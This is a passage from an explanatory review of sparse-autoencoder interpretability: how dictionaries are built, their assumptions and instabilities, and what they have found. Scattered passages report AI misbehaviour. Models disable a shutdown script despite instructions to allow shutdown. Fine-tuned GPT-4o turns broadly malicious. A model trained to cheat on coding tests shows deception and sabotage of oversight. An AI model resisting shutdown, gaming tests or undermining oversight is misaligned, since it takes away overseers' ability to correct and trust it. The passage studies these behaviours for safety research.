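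Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher cannot say beforehand that it is the one that answers the question, even if the concept is familiar. Their example is surprise, which everyone understands, though a researcher may not know that it predicts how many people click on a headline. In the flattery example, "the writer is a child" is unknown in the same sense. This definition makes the premise easier to accept, because the argument doesn't depend on faults so strange that nobody could conceive of them. It also weakens the conclusion, because a long enough list of ordinary concepts would eventually include the right one. The advantage of open-ended search would then be that it takes less work, and whether it does depends on the alternatives.

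### Hypotheses from reading what a model writes

One alternative is to read the model's output, as Nanda's team did when studying how models respond to shutdown. A model working in a computer terminal solves a series of maths problems, running a command to fetch each new one. It then reads a notice that the next time it runs the command, it will be shut down before finishing the series. The terminal also contains the shutdown script, which the model can disable. Models sometimes do so even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. An observer could easily take this for a self-preservation instinct.

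Examining the internals of a model as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been expensive, so the team began by reading the reasoning that the model wrote before acting. This reasoning suggested that the model was confused. It had been told both to finish the maths and to accept shutdown, could not do both, and sometimes put the maths first. When the team changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time. The team stopped there, without using a probe or a dictionary.

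Changing the prompt gave good evidence that conflicting instructions caused the behaviour in this model, but not that they cause it in every model. Palisade, a group that also studies shutdown resistance, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clarified instruction. Nanda's team guessed that models specialized for coding may treat the script as a puzzle to solve, but could not check this without access to their internals.

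In the shutdown case, the odd behaviour was already known, and reading only explained it. Reading can also reveal behaviour that nobody was looking for. Nanda says his team has been going through transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 and has found "a lot of weird stuff in there". This takes few resources compared with training a dictionary, and it weakens the claim that a team can name only what it has imagined.

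Reading transcripts is a poor way to detect concealment. Amodei compares asking a model whether it is deceptive to asking people whether they are terrorists, which can be informative but is unreliable. A fault that appears only in rare situations may also be absent from every transcript anyone reads. The case for using a model's internals to propose candidate faults is therefore strongest for faults that are hidden or rare, and weak for behaviour that shows up regularly in plain text.

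Researchers can also look for concepts nobody thought of without training a dictionary. In *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), an AI agent takes the average activation over a passage, retrieves the texts that match it best, guesses what they have in common and builds a direction for that concept. It then removes the direction from the average and searches again, accepting the concept only if the theme has disappeared from the new results. According to the paper, a trained dictionary that lacks a whole domain has to be retrained, whereas a retrieval system can index more documents. The agent can find only themes that appear in its documents and that it can put into words.

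### Casper's charge against dictionary demonstrations

A dictionary misses concepts too. Amodei suspects that even a small model contains a billion or more concepts, so Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would cover only a small fraction of that model's concepts. The assumptions built into the training method also determine which kinds of concept a dictionary can find.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, goes further and applies the word "streetlight" to the demonstrations that made dictionaries famous. About two weeks before Templeton and colleagues published their work on Claude 3 Sonnet, he wrote down ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on SAEs. In *EIS XIII* (2024), he judged that the paper had done the first three things on his list and none of the other seven, which included finding and removing a harmful behaviour at least as well as competing methods.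 He called the paper's experiments brilliant, but described the general approach as "illustrative examples, streetlight demos, and cherry-picked proofs of concept".

A reader asked whether the steering results counted as a practical task. Casper said they fell short because the researchers had not chosen a set of changes to the model in advance and then tried to make them with the dictionary. They had also not compared the dictionary with the many other ways of changing a model's behaviour, such as further training or ordinary steering. He admitted that a fair comparison would be awkward, because a dictionary takes a great deal of computation before anyone can use it.

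The bias he describes in his first reason is real. Templeton and colleagues chose the Golden Gate Bridge after seeing that the dictionary had a latent for it. If they had written down fifty concepts first, they might have found that some had no usable latent, and readers would have learned how often the method fails.

One reader defended the paper, saying it was important to know how far such techniques scale to larger models, and added that independent researchers could run some of the other experiments but not the scaling one. Joseph Bloom agreed with a similar complaint, that researchers had mainly applied existing techniques to a bigger model, and said that scale was the point. He also partly agreed with a commenter who claimed that all safety research on the current kind of AI system is inevitably streetlighting (looking where it is easiest to look).

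These replies are fair, but they don't answer Casper's demand for baselines. A better reply to the demand for a predetermined list is that such a list consists of known concepts, so a dictionary could do badly on it and still be good at suggesting unknown ones. A suitable test of discovery is to plant a fault in a model and see whether people who don't know what it is can find it. Amodei describes an exercise of this kind in which several teams succeeded, some of them using interpretability tools productively. Nanda's team admires the exercise but notes that the teams had data in which a few of the documents used to plant the fault were obviously suspicious, so some solutions came close to a clever text search.

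### How long to explore without a target

Looking for unknown faults takes time away from testing for known ones. Nanda's team divides its work into focused and exploratory projects. A focused project begins with a problem that matters for safety and a measurable task that stands in for it, such as making a model stop believing that it is in a test. An exploratory project begins in a promising setting, follows the researchers' curiosity, and ends with a measurable task.

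The team limits exploration to a period set in advance, ideally about two weeks, and researchers ask themselves every few days what they have found. At the end they look for a task on which their insight makes a difference. They may choose the task after the fact, and it can be as simple as predicting the effect of an intervention. If they can't find one, they may extend the project once, for another fixed period, and should then drop it. This advice comes from experience. Nanda says he learned little in the first half of 2024, when his team was improving how well SAEs rebuilt activations, and far more once it asked what SAEs could do. He concluded that they were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but did worse than simpler methods on known concepts.

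According to the DeepMind team, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works more freely. It takes an interesting question or behaviour and tries latents, probes, steering and anything else until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not much help along the way, and is wary of focusing on them too much. The DeepMind team regards his group as unusually successful at exploration and doesn't expect most researchers who drop the limits to do as well.

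Some critics reject the limits. They argue that nobody could have planned the most important breakthroughs, and that Newton and Darwin would have made no progress if they had first had to say how their work would be useful within ten years. The DeepMind team concedes that this may be true, says its own members disagree, and thinks some of the field should work without the limits. But it suspects that too many researchers already do, because they enjoy it. The team's defenders reply that most progress comes from small steps. Neither side has much evidence. Newton and Darwin are famous because their explorations succeeded, and nobody has counted the explorations that failed.

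### When a search beats a list

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. A team has 100 working days to find serious faults in a model and a list of 50 suspected faults. Testing for each one takes two days and detects the fault, if present, 80% of the time. Alternatively, the team can spend 40 days training a dictionary and then search its latents for faults, at half a day per latent. Three in every hundred latents expose a serious fault that is not on the list. For simplicity, the calculation ignores any listed faults the search finds, which puts the search at a disadvantage.

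If the team spends all its time on the list and eight of its 50 suspicions are correct, it finds 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 faults on average. If it spends all its time on the search, it examines 120 latents and finds 3.6 faults on average. It could also run the 20 likeliest tests and use the remaining 60 days to search 40 latents. In the table, those 20 tests are assumed to cover seven of the eight correct suspicions, or two of the three if only three are correct.

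| Plan | Faults found if 8 suspicions are correct | Faults found if 3 are correct |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 tests | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| Search only | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 20 likeliest tests, then a smaller search | 6.8 | 2.8 |

The search alone beats the full list when four or fewer of the 50 suspicions are correct. Reading transcripts first would favour the list, because it would improve the suspicions. A ready-made dictionary would favour the search, because the team could then examine 200 latents and find six faults, which beats the list unless at least eight suspicions are correct. Even without the dictionary, the search alone matches the full list at eight correct suspicions if a fault that nobody suspected is about 1.8 times as serious as a listed one.

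The weakest assumption is that three latents in a hundred expose a fault. If only one in a hundred did, the search would find 1.2 faults and do worse than the full list in both columns. A team picking at random from millions of latents would probably do far worse than one in a hundred, so it needs a good way to choose which ones to examine.

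## How a sparse dictionary is built and what it assumes

A team searching a dictionary can examine only the latents that training produced. Those latents depend on the model, but also on choices researchers make before they see any data.

### From activations to latents

Researchers first pick a point in the model, such as the residual stream after a middle layer. They run the model on a large body of text and save the activation at that point for every token. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used a billion tokens of web text for each of its main GPT-2 dictionaries.

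An encoder then converts each activation $h$ into a list of latent activations:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ holds the weights of one latent, so a latent works much like a linear probe that nobody has given a concept. The ReLU function replaces negative results with zero, and a latent is active when its value is above zero. A decoder rebuilds the original activation from these values:

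$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's activation, sums the results, and adds a constant vector. A dictionary usually has far more latents than the model's activation vector has dimensions. For *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of up to 98,304 latents on GPT-2 small, whose activation vectors have 768 dimensions.

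With that many latents, the network could rebuild almost anything by using hundreds at once, and no latent would need to mean anything. The training loss therefore has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first part of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total activation of the latents. Researchers set its weight $\lambda$. They also keep every decoder direction at length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making directions longer and activations smaller.

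Suppose activations have two numbers, and a dictionary has three latents: "blue" with direction (1, 0), "square" with direction (0, 1), and "blue square" with direction (0.6, 0.8). The decoder can rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly with "blue" at 3 and "square" at 4, or with "blue square" alone at 5. If $\lambda$ is 1, the loss is 7 for the first and 5 for the second, so training favours the single latent. Lowering that latent to 4.5 gives a reconstruction of (2.7, 3.6) and an error of 0.25, which reduces the total loss to 4.75. An L1 penalty therefore makes latent activations too small, as well as reducing how many latents are active.

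The TopK variant removes the penalty and fixes the number of active latents instead. It computes a value for every latent, keeps the $k$ largest, and sets the rest to zero:

$$f = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2$$

If the encoder used the same three directions as the decoder and no constants, the values for (3, 4) would be 3, 4 and 5. With $k = 1$, only "blue square" would remain, with its value of 5 unchanged. TopK training usually adds a loss term that trains latents that have stopped activating to reconstruct what the active latents miss. JumpReLU, a third variant, learns a separate threshold for each latent and leaves values above it unchanged.

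No variant rebuilds real activations perfectly. On layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents, Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK dictionary captured 89.2% of the variation in the activations using 64 active latents per token, while an L1 dictionary with 62 captured 83.3%. Replacing the original activations with a reconstruction therefore disturbs the model's computation even before anyone edits a latent. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), describes a simple correction that keeps the original activation and adds only the change that comes from editing the latent.

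### Writing and scoring labels

The latents in a newly trained dictionary are numbered but unlabeled. To label one, researchers collect passages that activate it, mark the tokens where it is active, and ask a language model what those tokens have in common. In an example from EleutherAI, a research group that has released software for this work, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", which suggests a latent for idioms. Labels based on passages sampled from the whole range of activation strengths worked better than labels based only on the strongest activations, which were too narrow.

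The usual way to score a label is to test whether a language model can use it to predict the latent's activity on other passages. In detection scoring, the model reads the label and several new passages and picks those in which the latent should be active. In fuzzing, it reads passages with marked tokens and says which are marked correctly. In simulation, an older method, the model predicts the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the real values. Simulation needs about 24,000 prompt tokens for five passages, whereas detection needs fewer than 800.

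This difference made labelling affordable. At July 2024 prices, EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods. At the same rates, labelling the 34 million latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would cost roughly $30,000 to $190,000.

The labels are often mediocre. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, labelled every latent in two dictionaries of 32,768 latents and got an average detection score of 0.72 out of 1. One cause is that labels can be too broad or too narrow. If a latent is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. Testing on random passages rarely reveals that the first label is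 too broad, because few of them contain "stop".

A label can also name a concept even though the latent detects a string of letters. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. One latent labelled as mentions of coffee was active on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese. Another, labelled "references to coffee", was also active on "coffin". When the researchers pushed this latent far below its normal value and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" where it had previously written "coffin". A third latent had a label about exposure to hazards but was just as active on a photographer's exposure settings. The researchers picked these cases by hand, so they show that such mistakes are easy to find but not how common they are.

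Some latents have no sensible label based on the text that activates them. EleutherAI describes one in a small model called Pythia that was active on assorted function words and punctuation. Its direction raised the scores of "she", "her" and "herself" as the next token, so the accurate label described its effect on the output. A scoring method that tests only when a latent is active would mark that label as wrong. High scores can also mislead, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents from a randomly initialised GPT-2 could get them.

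### Why unlabelled data needs an assumption

In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved a limit on methods that try to recover separate underlying factors from data without labels. For example, suppose two independent factors generate the data and both follow the same bell curve, so a plot of many examples is a round cloud. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new factors, each a mixture of the originals, that are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Both descriptions fit every possible dataset equally well, so collecting more data can't reveal which is right. The researchers proved that, for independent factors more generally, infinitely many such mixtures fit the data.

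In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) apply this lesson to dictionaries, arguing that a dictionary's built-in assumptions must match how the model stores its concepts. The main assumption is sparsity. If two factors are each usually zero and rarely occur together, the cloud of points looks like a cross rather than a disc, and only axes along the arms of the cross keep both factors sparse. If the assumption is true, it determines which axes are correct. But if two concepts usually occur together, or one always implies the other, the sparsest description may not be the one the model uses.

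The same difficulty affects an unsupervised search for a single concept. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, cite Burns and colleagues (2023) for finding a direction for "knowledge" without supervision. Their method starts with yes-or-no questions, and turns each into two statements, one that answers yes and one that answers no. Exactly one of the two is true, so a probe for truth should give them probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that add up to 1. The method searches for a probe that minimises

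$$(p^+ - (1 - p^-))^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes always answering 0.5. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. Training uses no labels for which statements are true.

Farquhar and colleagues objected that other properties behave this way too. "Alice would agree with this statement" also holds for exactly one statement in each pair, if Alice has an opinion on every question. A probe for Alice's opinions could therefore reach the same low loss as a probe for truth, and which one the search finds may depend on what the model represents most prominently. Researchers can check the probe on questions they know the answers to, but this reintroduces labels and leaves the hardest questions untested.

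### Directions and flat boundaries

Since a decoder adds up directions, every standard dictionary assumes that the model stores properties as directions. Hindupur and colleagues show that the encoder adds stricter assumptions, which differ between variants.

With ReLU or JumpReLU, a latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. A concept can have its own latent only if such a boundary separates it from everything else. Suppose a model stores "small", "medium" and "large" as 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. Any flat boundary that puts 2 on the active side also puts 1 or 3 there, so no single latent can be active for "medium" alone. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest latents active, which makes the region where each latent is active more flexible, but these regions depend on angle. Because $k$ is the same for every token, TopK also assumes that all concepts take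 up the same number of dimensions.

| Variant | Can it isolate concepts that no flat boundary separates? | Can it handle concepts with different numbers of dimensions? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | No | Yes |
| JumpReLU | No | Yes |
| TopK | Sometimes, if they differ in angle | No |

Models seem to contain concepts that break each assumption. Earlier studies found that truth lies along a single direction, that the days of the week lie around a circle in two dimensions, and that some properties depend on the size of the activation. Hindupur and colleagues tested dictionaries on artificial data, real activations and large natural datasets, and found that the dictionaries missed concepts that violated their assumptions. They then designed an encoder that allows for concepts of different dimensions and concepts that depend on activation size, and it recovered concepts that the other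 dictionaries had missed.

They conclude that no dictionary design is best for every model, and that researchers should choose one that fits how the model stores its concepts. This advice is hard to follow because researchers are largely trying to find out how the model stores its concepts in the first place. A practical substitute is to train several kinds of dictionary on the same activations, since a concept that appears in only one of them may be one the others could not detect.

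### What a sparsity rule rewards

In the worked example, one "blue square" latent incurred a smaller sparsity penalty than separate latents for "blue" and "square". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that the same penalty can cause a latent that seems to track a feature reliably to stay inactive on some inputs that contain the feature.

If the properties "starts with S" and "is the word short" are directions of length 1 at right angles, rebuilding the word "short" with one latent for each property gives an L1 penalty of 2. A single latent halfway between the two directions rebuilds it exactly with a penalty of about 1.41. Training therefore tends to put the "starts with S" direction inside the "short" latent and to switch off the general "starts with S" latent on that word. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, and prove that it lowers the loss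 whenever one property always implies another.

They first demonstrated it with artificial data containing four known properties. When the properties occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four. When the researchers changed the data so that the second property occurred only alongside the first, the latent for the first stopped activating whenever the second was present. The other two properties, which were still independent, were unaffected.

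The researchers found the same pattern in a public dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. One latent looked like a detector for words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of S words it detects, was 0.81. It was active on several S words but not on "short", although the model could spell that word and a linear probe classified it correctly. A separate latent for "short" was active instead. Its direction overlapped with the probe's only a fifth as much as the S latent's did, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Ablating it hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other latent. Ablating it had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part from its direction.

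Absorption occurred in every dictionary that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more frequent in larger and sparser dictionaries. No dictionary had first-letter latents as accurate as a linear probe. The tests used spelling because the right answer is always known, and the rate may differ for other concepts. But the cause would apply to any concept with common special cases. A latent for deception could be inactive on lies about money, for instance, if another latent covered those, so an auditor who saw it inactive could not conclude that the model was being honest.

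The number of latents allowed to be active on each input, $k$, also affects how many of the true directions a dictionary recovers. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data generated from 128 known directions, in which a TopK dictionary recovered 98.4% of them with $k = 20$ but only 23.4% with $k = 50$. Another method, which groups latents by how often they should be active, recovered all of them when the groups covered the right frequencies and 3.9% when they did not. With a real model, researchers don't know the right frequencies or the right $k$.

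A latent could pass every test of when it is active even if the model doesn't use the concept it is labelled with. Suppose a model draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers summarise the request in fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and the remaining layers use only those numbers to draw. Someone then trains a dictionary on the later layers, using many requests for many animals. Every animal has a value for all fifty numbers, so describing a drawing with them can't be sparse, whereas "giraffe" describes the whole drawing with one latent. The dictionary would probably contain "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might contain "fat giraffe". All of these labels could pass the tests, but the later layers don't use the concept of a giraffe. If a researcher set the fifty numbers to suitable values, the model could draw a unicorn even if none had appeared in its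 training data, and a list of animals wouldn't explain how.

Defenders reply that a language model does thousands of different things, and any one passage involves only a few of them. The variables for drawing animals would then be inactive in most text, and therefore sparse. A dictionary with a limited number of latents might also do better to use fifty for those variables than a thousand for separate animals. This reply is plausible for small dictionaries of large models, but weaker as dictionaries grow, because the limit on latents matters less.

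### How many latents

Leask and colleagues studied increasingly large dictionaries to test whether any size gives a canonical set of units, meaning a set that is unique and complete, and whose units cannot be broken down further.

To test whether a smaller dictionary was complete, researchers inserted latents from a larger one into it, one at a time. If a latent improved the reconstruction, it carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it made the reconstruction worse, it duplicated something already there, and the researchers replaced its counterparts with it. They moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 and found both kinds of latent at each step, so the smaller dictionaries were missing some things and had others in a coarser form. An earlier study had found that a single latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary, for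 letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

To see whether the latents could be broken down, they trained a second dictionary on the directions of the first. A latent for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Many of the components resembled latents from smaller dictionaries, as expected from the "blue square" example. A larger dictionary therefore adds both new concepts and mixtures of concepts that the smaller one already had separately.

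This weakens the hope that a large enough dictionary will converge on the model's true units. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether such units exist, and they recommend trying several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. But nobody can know in advance which size suits a search for unknown faults. For example, if a small dictionary has a separate latent for "the writer is a child", a large one might represent that concept only within combined latents such as "child asking for homework help".

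### Which layer and which text

A dictionary describes only the place in the model where researchers collected the activations. Ronge and colleagues found that steering worked best in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, while it tended to produce chaotic text in early layers and had little effect in late ones, though they did not measure this systematically. Chanin and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 2B, ablating latents at a word itself did little after layer 17, because attention heads had already copied the information about the word's first letter to a later token. Researchers who looked only at the word could wrongly conclude that the information was unimportant. Researchers can also train a dictionary on the output of one component, or train a transcoder, a variant that predicts a component's output from its input.

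The training text determines which concepts can appear often enough to be worth a latent. For example, Kissane and colleagues mostly got good latents for refusal only by training on chat-formatted text. Training on text related to a suspected rare fault should improve the odds of finding it, but choosing that text requires a guess about the fault, which open-ended search was meant to avoid.

Text from outside sources may also differ from what the model normally processes. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a study in which dictionaries trained on text the model had generated were more consistent across training runs.

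### The random seed

A random number generator sets the dictionary's initial weights. Researchers choose the generator's starting number, the seed, arbitrarily. A method that uncovers the model's own units should therefore produce much the same latents whatever the seed.

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of TopK dictionaries on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired each latent in one dictionary with its best counterpart in the other. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both matched the same counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. With 32,768 latents trained on a layer of Pythia 160M, 42% were shared. With 131,000 latents trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Even across nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35%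 of the latents in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, with a label that scored 0.865. Its nearest counterpart in the other run was active on stray characters inside longer words. A team that had trained only the second dictionary would have missed the first latent.

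Earlier work found more agreement between seeds. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training was robust to a change of seed, and Paulo and Belrose note that previous work on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents shared. Those dictionaries were smaller and used ReLU instead of TopK. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that L1 training gives more overlap, and that overlap falls as dictionaries grow.

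Gerasimov and colleagues examined the effect on a larger scale, with 96 TopK dictionaries of GPT-2's layer 7. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. L1 training reduced this unstable group to 0.3%, but with the poorer reconstruction noted earlier. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after ten billion tokens. Dictionaries can likewise behave well functionally without having reproducible latents, according to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

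The researchers also found that the unstable latents mattered less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and their labels mentioned substrings much more often. Even when the researchers switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to make up for their lower frequency, the reconstruction barely changed. However, these tests measure average importance on ordinary text, so a latent for a rare and dangerous behaviour would also look unimportant.

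Individual unstable latents rarely came back, but together they covered a similar region of activation space in every run. To see how this could happen, the researchers generated artificial data from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 80 spread throughout the space and 20 crowded into one plane. Dictionaries trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each run divided the plane differently. This is similar to the round cloud, where many sets of axes fit equally well. The experiment suggests that researchers should sometimes treat a whole group of latents as the finding, though it doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model has this cause.

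### Using an imperfect list

Few of these researchers conclude that dictionaries are useless. Paulo and Belrose call the result a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", and Leask and colleagues think dictionaries may be useful even if they don't find canonical units. If a dictionary is used to generate hypotheses, a latent that appears with only one seed can be as valuable as a stable one. In the flattery example, a test that varies the writer's age gives the same result regardless of how the team got the idea.

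The defence holds only if someone checks the labels. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label as a hypothesis and rank the evidence for it. A handful of strongly activating examples is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger if the label predicts the latent's activity on unseen passages, and stronger still if those passages include near misses, such as "coffin" for a latent about coffee. A claim about what the latent does in the model also needs an intervention, with a control for reconstruction error.

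Researchers can also improve the list of latents before checking it. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed duplicates, and initialized a new dictionary with those most likely to reappear. After brief training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary dictionary and had more stable latents. Selecting for stability makes sense for a dictionary that many people will reuse, but a team looking for rare faults may prefer to keep the whole pool, including latents that appeared only once.

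Checking candidate features can remove false ones but can't supply missing ones. Paulo and Belrose describe the hope that a complete list of a model's features would let people verify claims about it, such as that it will never lie. The list would need to have no gaps, but dictionaries differ with size, text and seed. Each latent would also need to be active whenever its concept was present, and absorption undermines this. A dictionary can therefore give a team good reasons to investigate a fault, but a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model has no faults.

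## What dictionaries have found that researchers did not expect

The case for open-ended search depends on what searches have found, because a search that finds nothing proves little. Four tests distinguish a discovery made with a dictionary from a known idea that someone has located in a dictionary.

A finding passes the test of novelty if nobody had stated the hypothesis before. A hypothesis links a concept to an outcome, so the concept may be familiar, as surprise was in the headline example. The test of origin requires that the latents led to the hypothesis. A team that starts with labelled examples of a concept and looks up the best-matching latent fails this test, because it is using the dictionary as a probe. The test of confirmation requires some evidence from outside the dictionary. Steering along a latent's direction shows that the direction has an effect, but the latent's label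 could still be wrong. The test of economy requires that a simpler method would not have found the same thing as easily.

Five published findings have uneven results on these tests.

| Finding | Novelty | Origin | Confirmation | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents that signal whether a model can recall an entity | Partly | Partly | Yes | Untested |
| "Persona" latents behind emergent misalignment | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
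| Concepts that predict clicks on headlines | Some of them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A stray phrase that a model learned from its training data | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Binding sites in a protein model | No | Yes | Yes | Not relevant, since biologists knew them |

### Entities a model can and can't recall

Language models sometimes invent facts about people or films they have no information about. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for latents that separate the entities a model can recall facts about from those it can't. The researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and prompted Gemma 2 2B and 9B to complete facts about each. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest.

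Researchers scored every latent in a set of public dictionaries by the share of known entities on which it was active, minus the share of unknown ones. They ranked latents by their lowest score across the four types of entity, so that a latent that worked only for films would rank poorly, and discarded those active on more than 2% of random tokens. The best latent for known entities was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the best one for unknown entities was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

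Steering showed that these directions affect what the model does. When the researchers raised the unknown-entity latent in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities and also declined a question about a famous basketball player. Raising the known-entity latent made it invent an answer about a player who doesn't exist. This steering was strong, at about twice the normal size of the activation, so removing the unknown-entity direction gave more persuasive evidence. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the model's weights so that no component could write along that direction. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

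Some of the confirmation comes from direct measurements that don't depend on the dictionary. In Gemma 2 2B, the attention heads that fetch facts about an entity attend more to its name when the entity is known. Steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced that attention even for known entities. The unknown-entity latents were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, though a few of the titles may have appeared in the data anyway.

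The finding does less well on the other tests. Gottesman and Geva had already trained probes on the activations of entity names, and Ferrando and colleagues cite their result that the probes' performance tracked how accurately the model answered questions about the entities. Ferrando and colleagues added a pair of directions that worked across four types of entity and controlled refusal. The dictionaries had been trained on the base model, before chat training, which suggests that chat training reused an existing mechanism. But the search for latents began with entities labelled as known or unknown, so the hypothesis came first. The same labels would have been enough to train a probe or compute a difference in means. The main comparisons were with random latents and random directions, which show that an arbitrary direction doesn't have the same effect, but not that a dictionary was needed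 to find one that does.

A smaller result in the same paper is closer to a discovery. The researchers looked for latents whose activation differed between right and wrong answers, without specifying what they would represent. In Gemma 2B, the best one separated the two with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary web text, it was most active on statements such as "the cause of the fire remains under investigation". Its label, something like "undisclosed or unknown", came from the text that activated it.

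### Persona latents and a simple contrast

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Training on bad advice has the same effect. After training on wrong answers about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. It was unclear why such narrow training changed the model so broadly.

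In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used model diffing, which here meant comparing the model's latents before and after the training. They trained a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from its pretraining data. They then ran the original and retrained models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the misbehaviour, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment with no more than 10% incoherent replies. Steering with the same ten in the opposite direction reduced misalignment in the retrained models.

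The strongest, which the team called the "toxic persona" latent, was tenth in the ranking. In pretraining text it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chat logs it was active on role-play jailbreaks. Several of the others were active on sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice. The team's explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from its pretraining text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. Those characters also behave badly in other ways, so the model does too.

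This explanation is fairly novel. Others had proposed that a model's truthfulness depends on which persona it infers from the context, but the team found the link to emergent misalignment through the latents. The ranking of latents used prompts already known to trigger the misbehaviour, but when the team repeated it using only the training examples, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100 out of 2.1 million. The team didn't know whether it could have identified the causally relevant latents without an evaluation of the misbehaviour.

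Outside evidence came from models that write out their reasoning. The team used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect answers. Its written reasoning then sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona, or to "AntiGPT" and "DAN", names that users have given to jailbroken versions of ChatGPT. These references were much more common than in models rewarded for correct answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, applied the same kind of comparison to four open-weight models and again found latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering a single latent produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously well-behaved models. When they traced the latents back to a million web documents, they retrieved recurring stories about villains and domination.

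The latent was also more sensitive than the team's main behavioural test, which makes it useful even if the explanation is wrong. Its activation rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score stayed at zero until 25% were bad for health advice and 75% for code. The latent's activation also rose in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests, which scored 0% on the main evaluation but did worse on separate tests for deception and sabotage of oversight.

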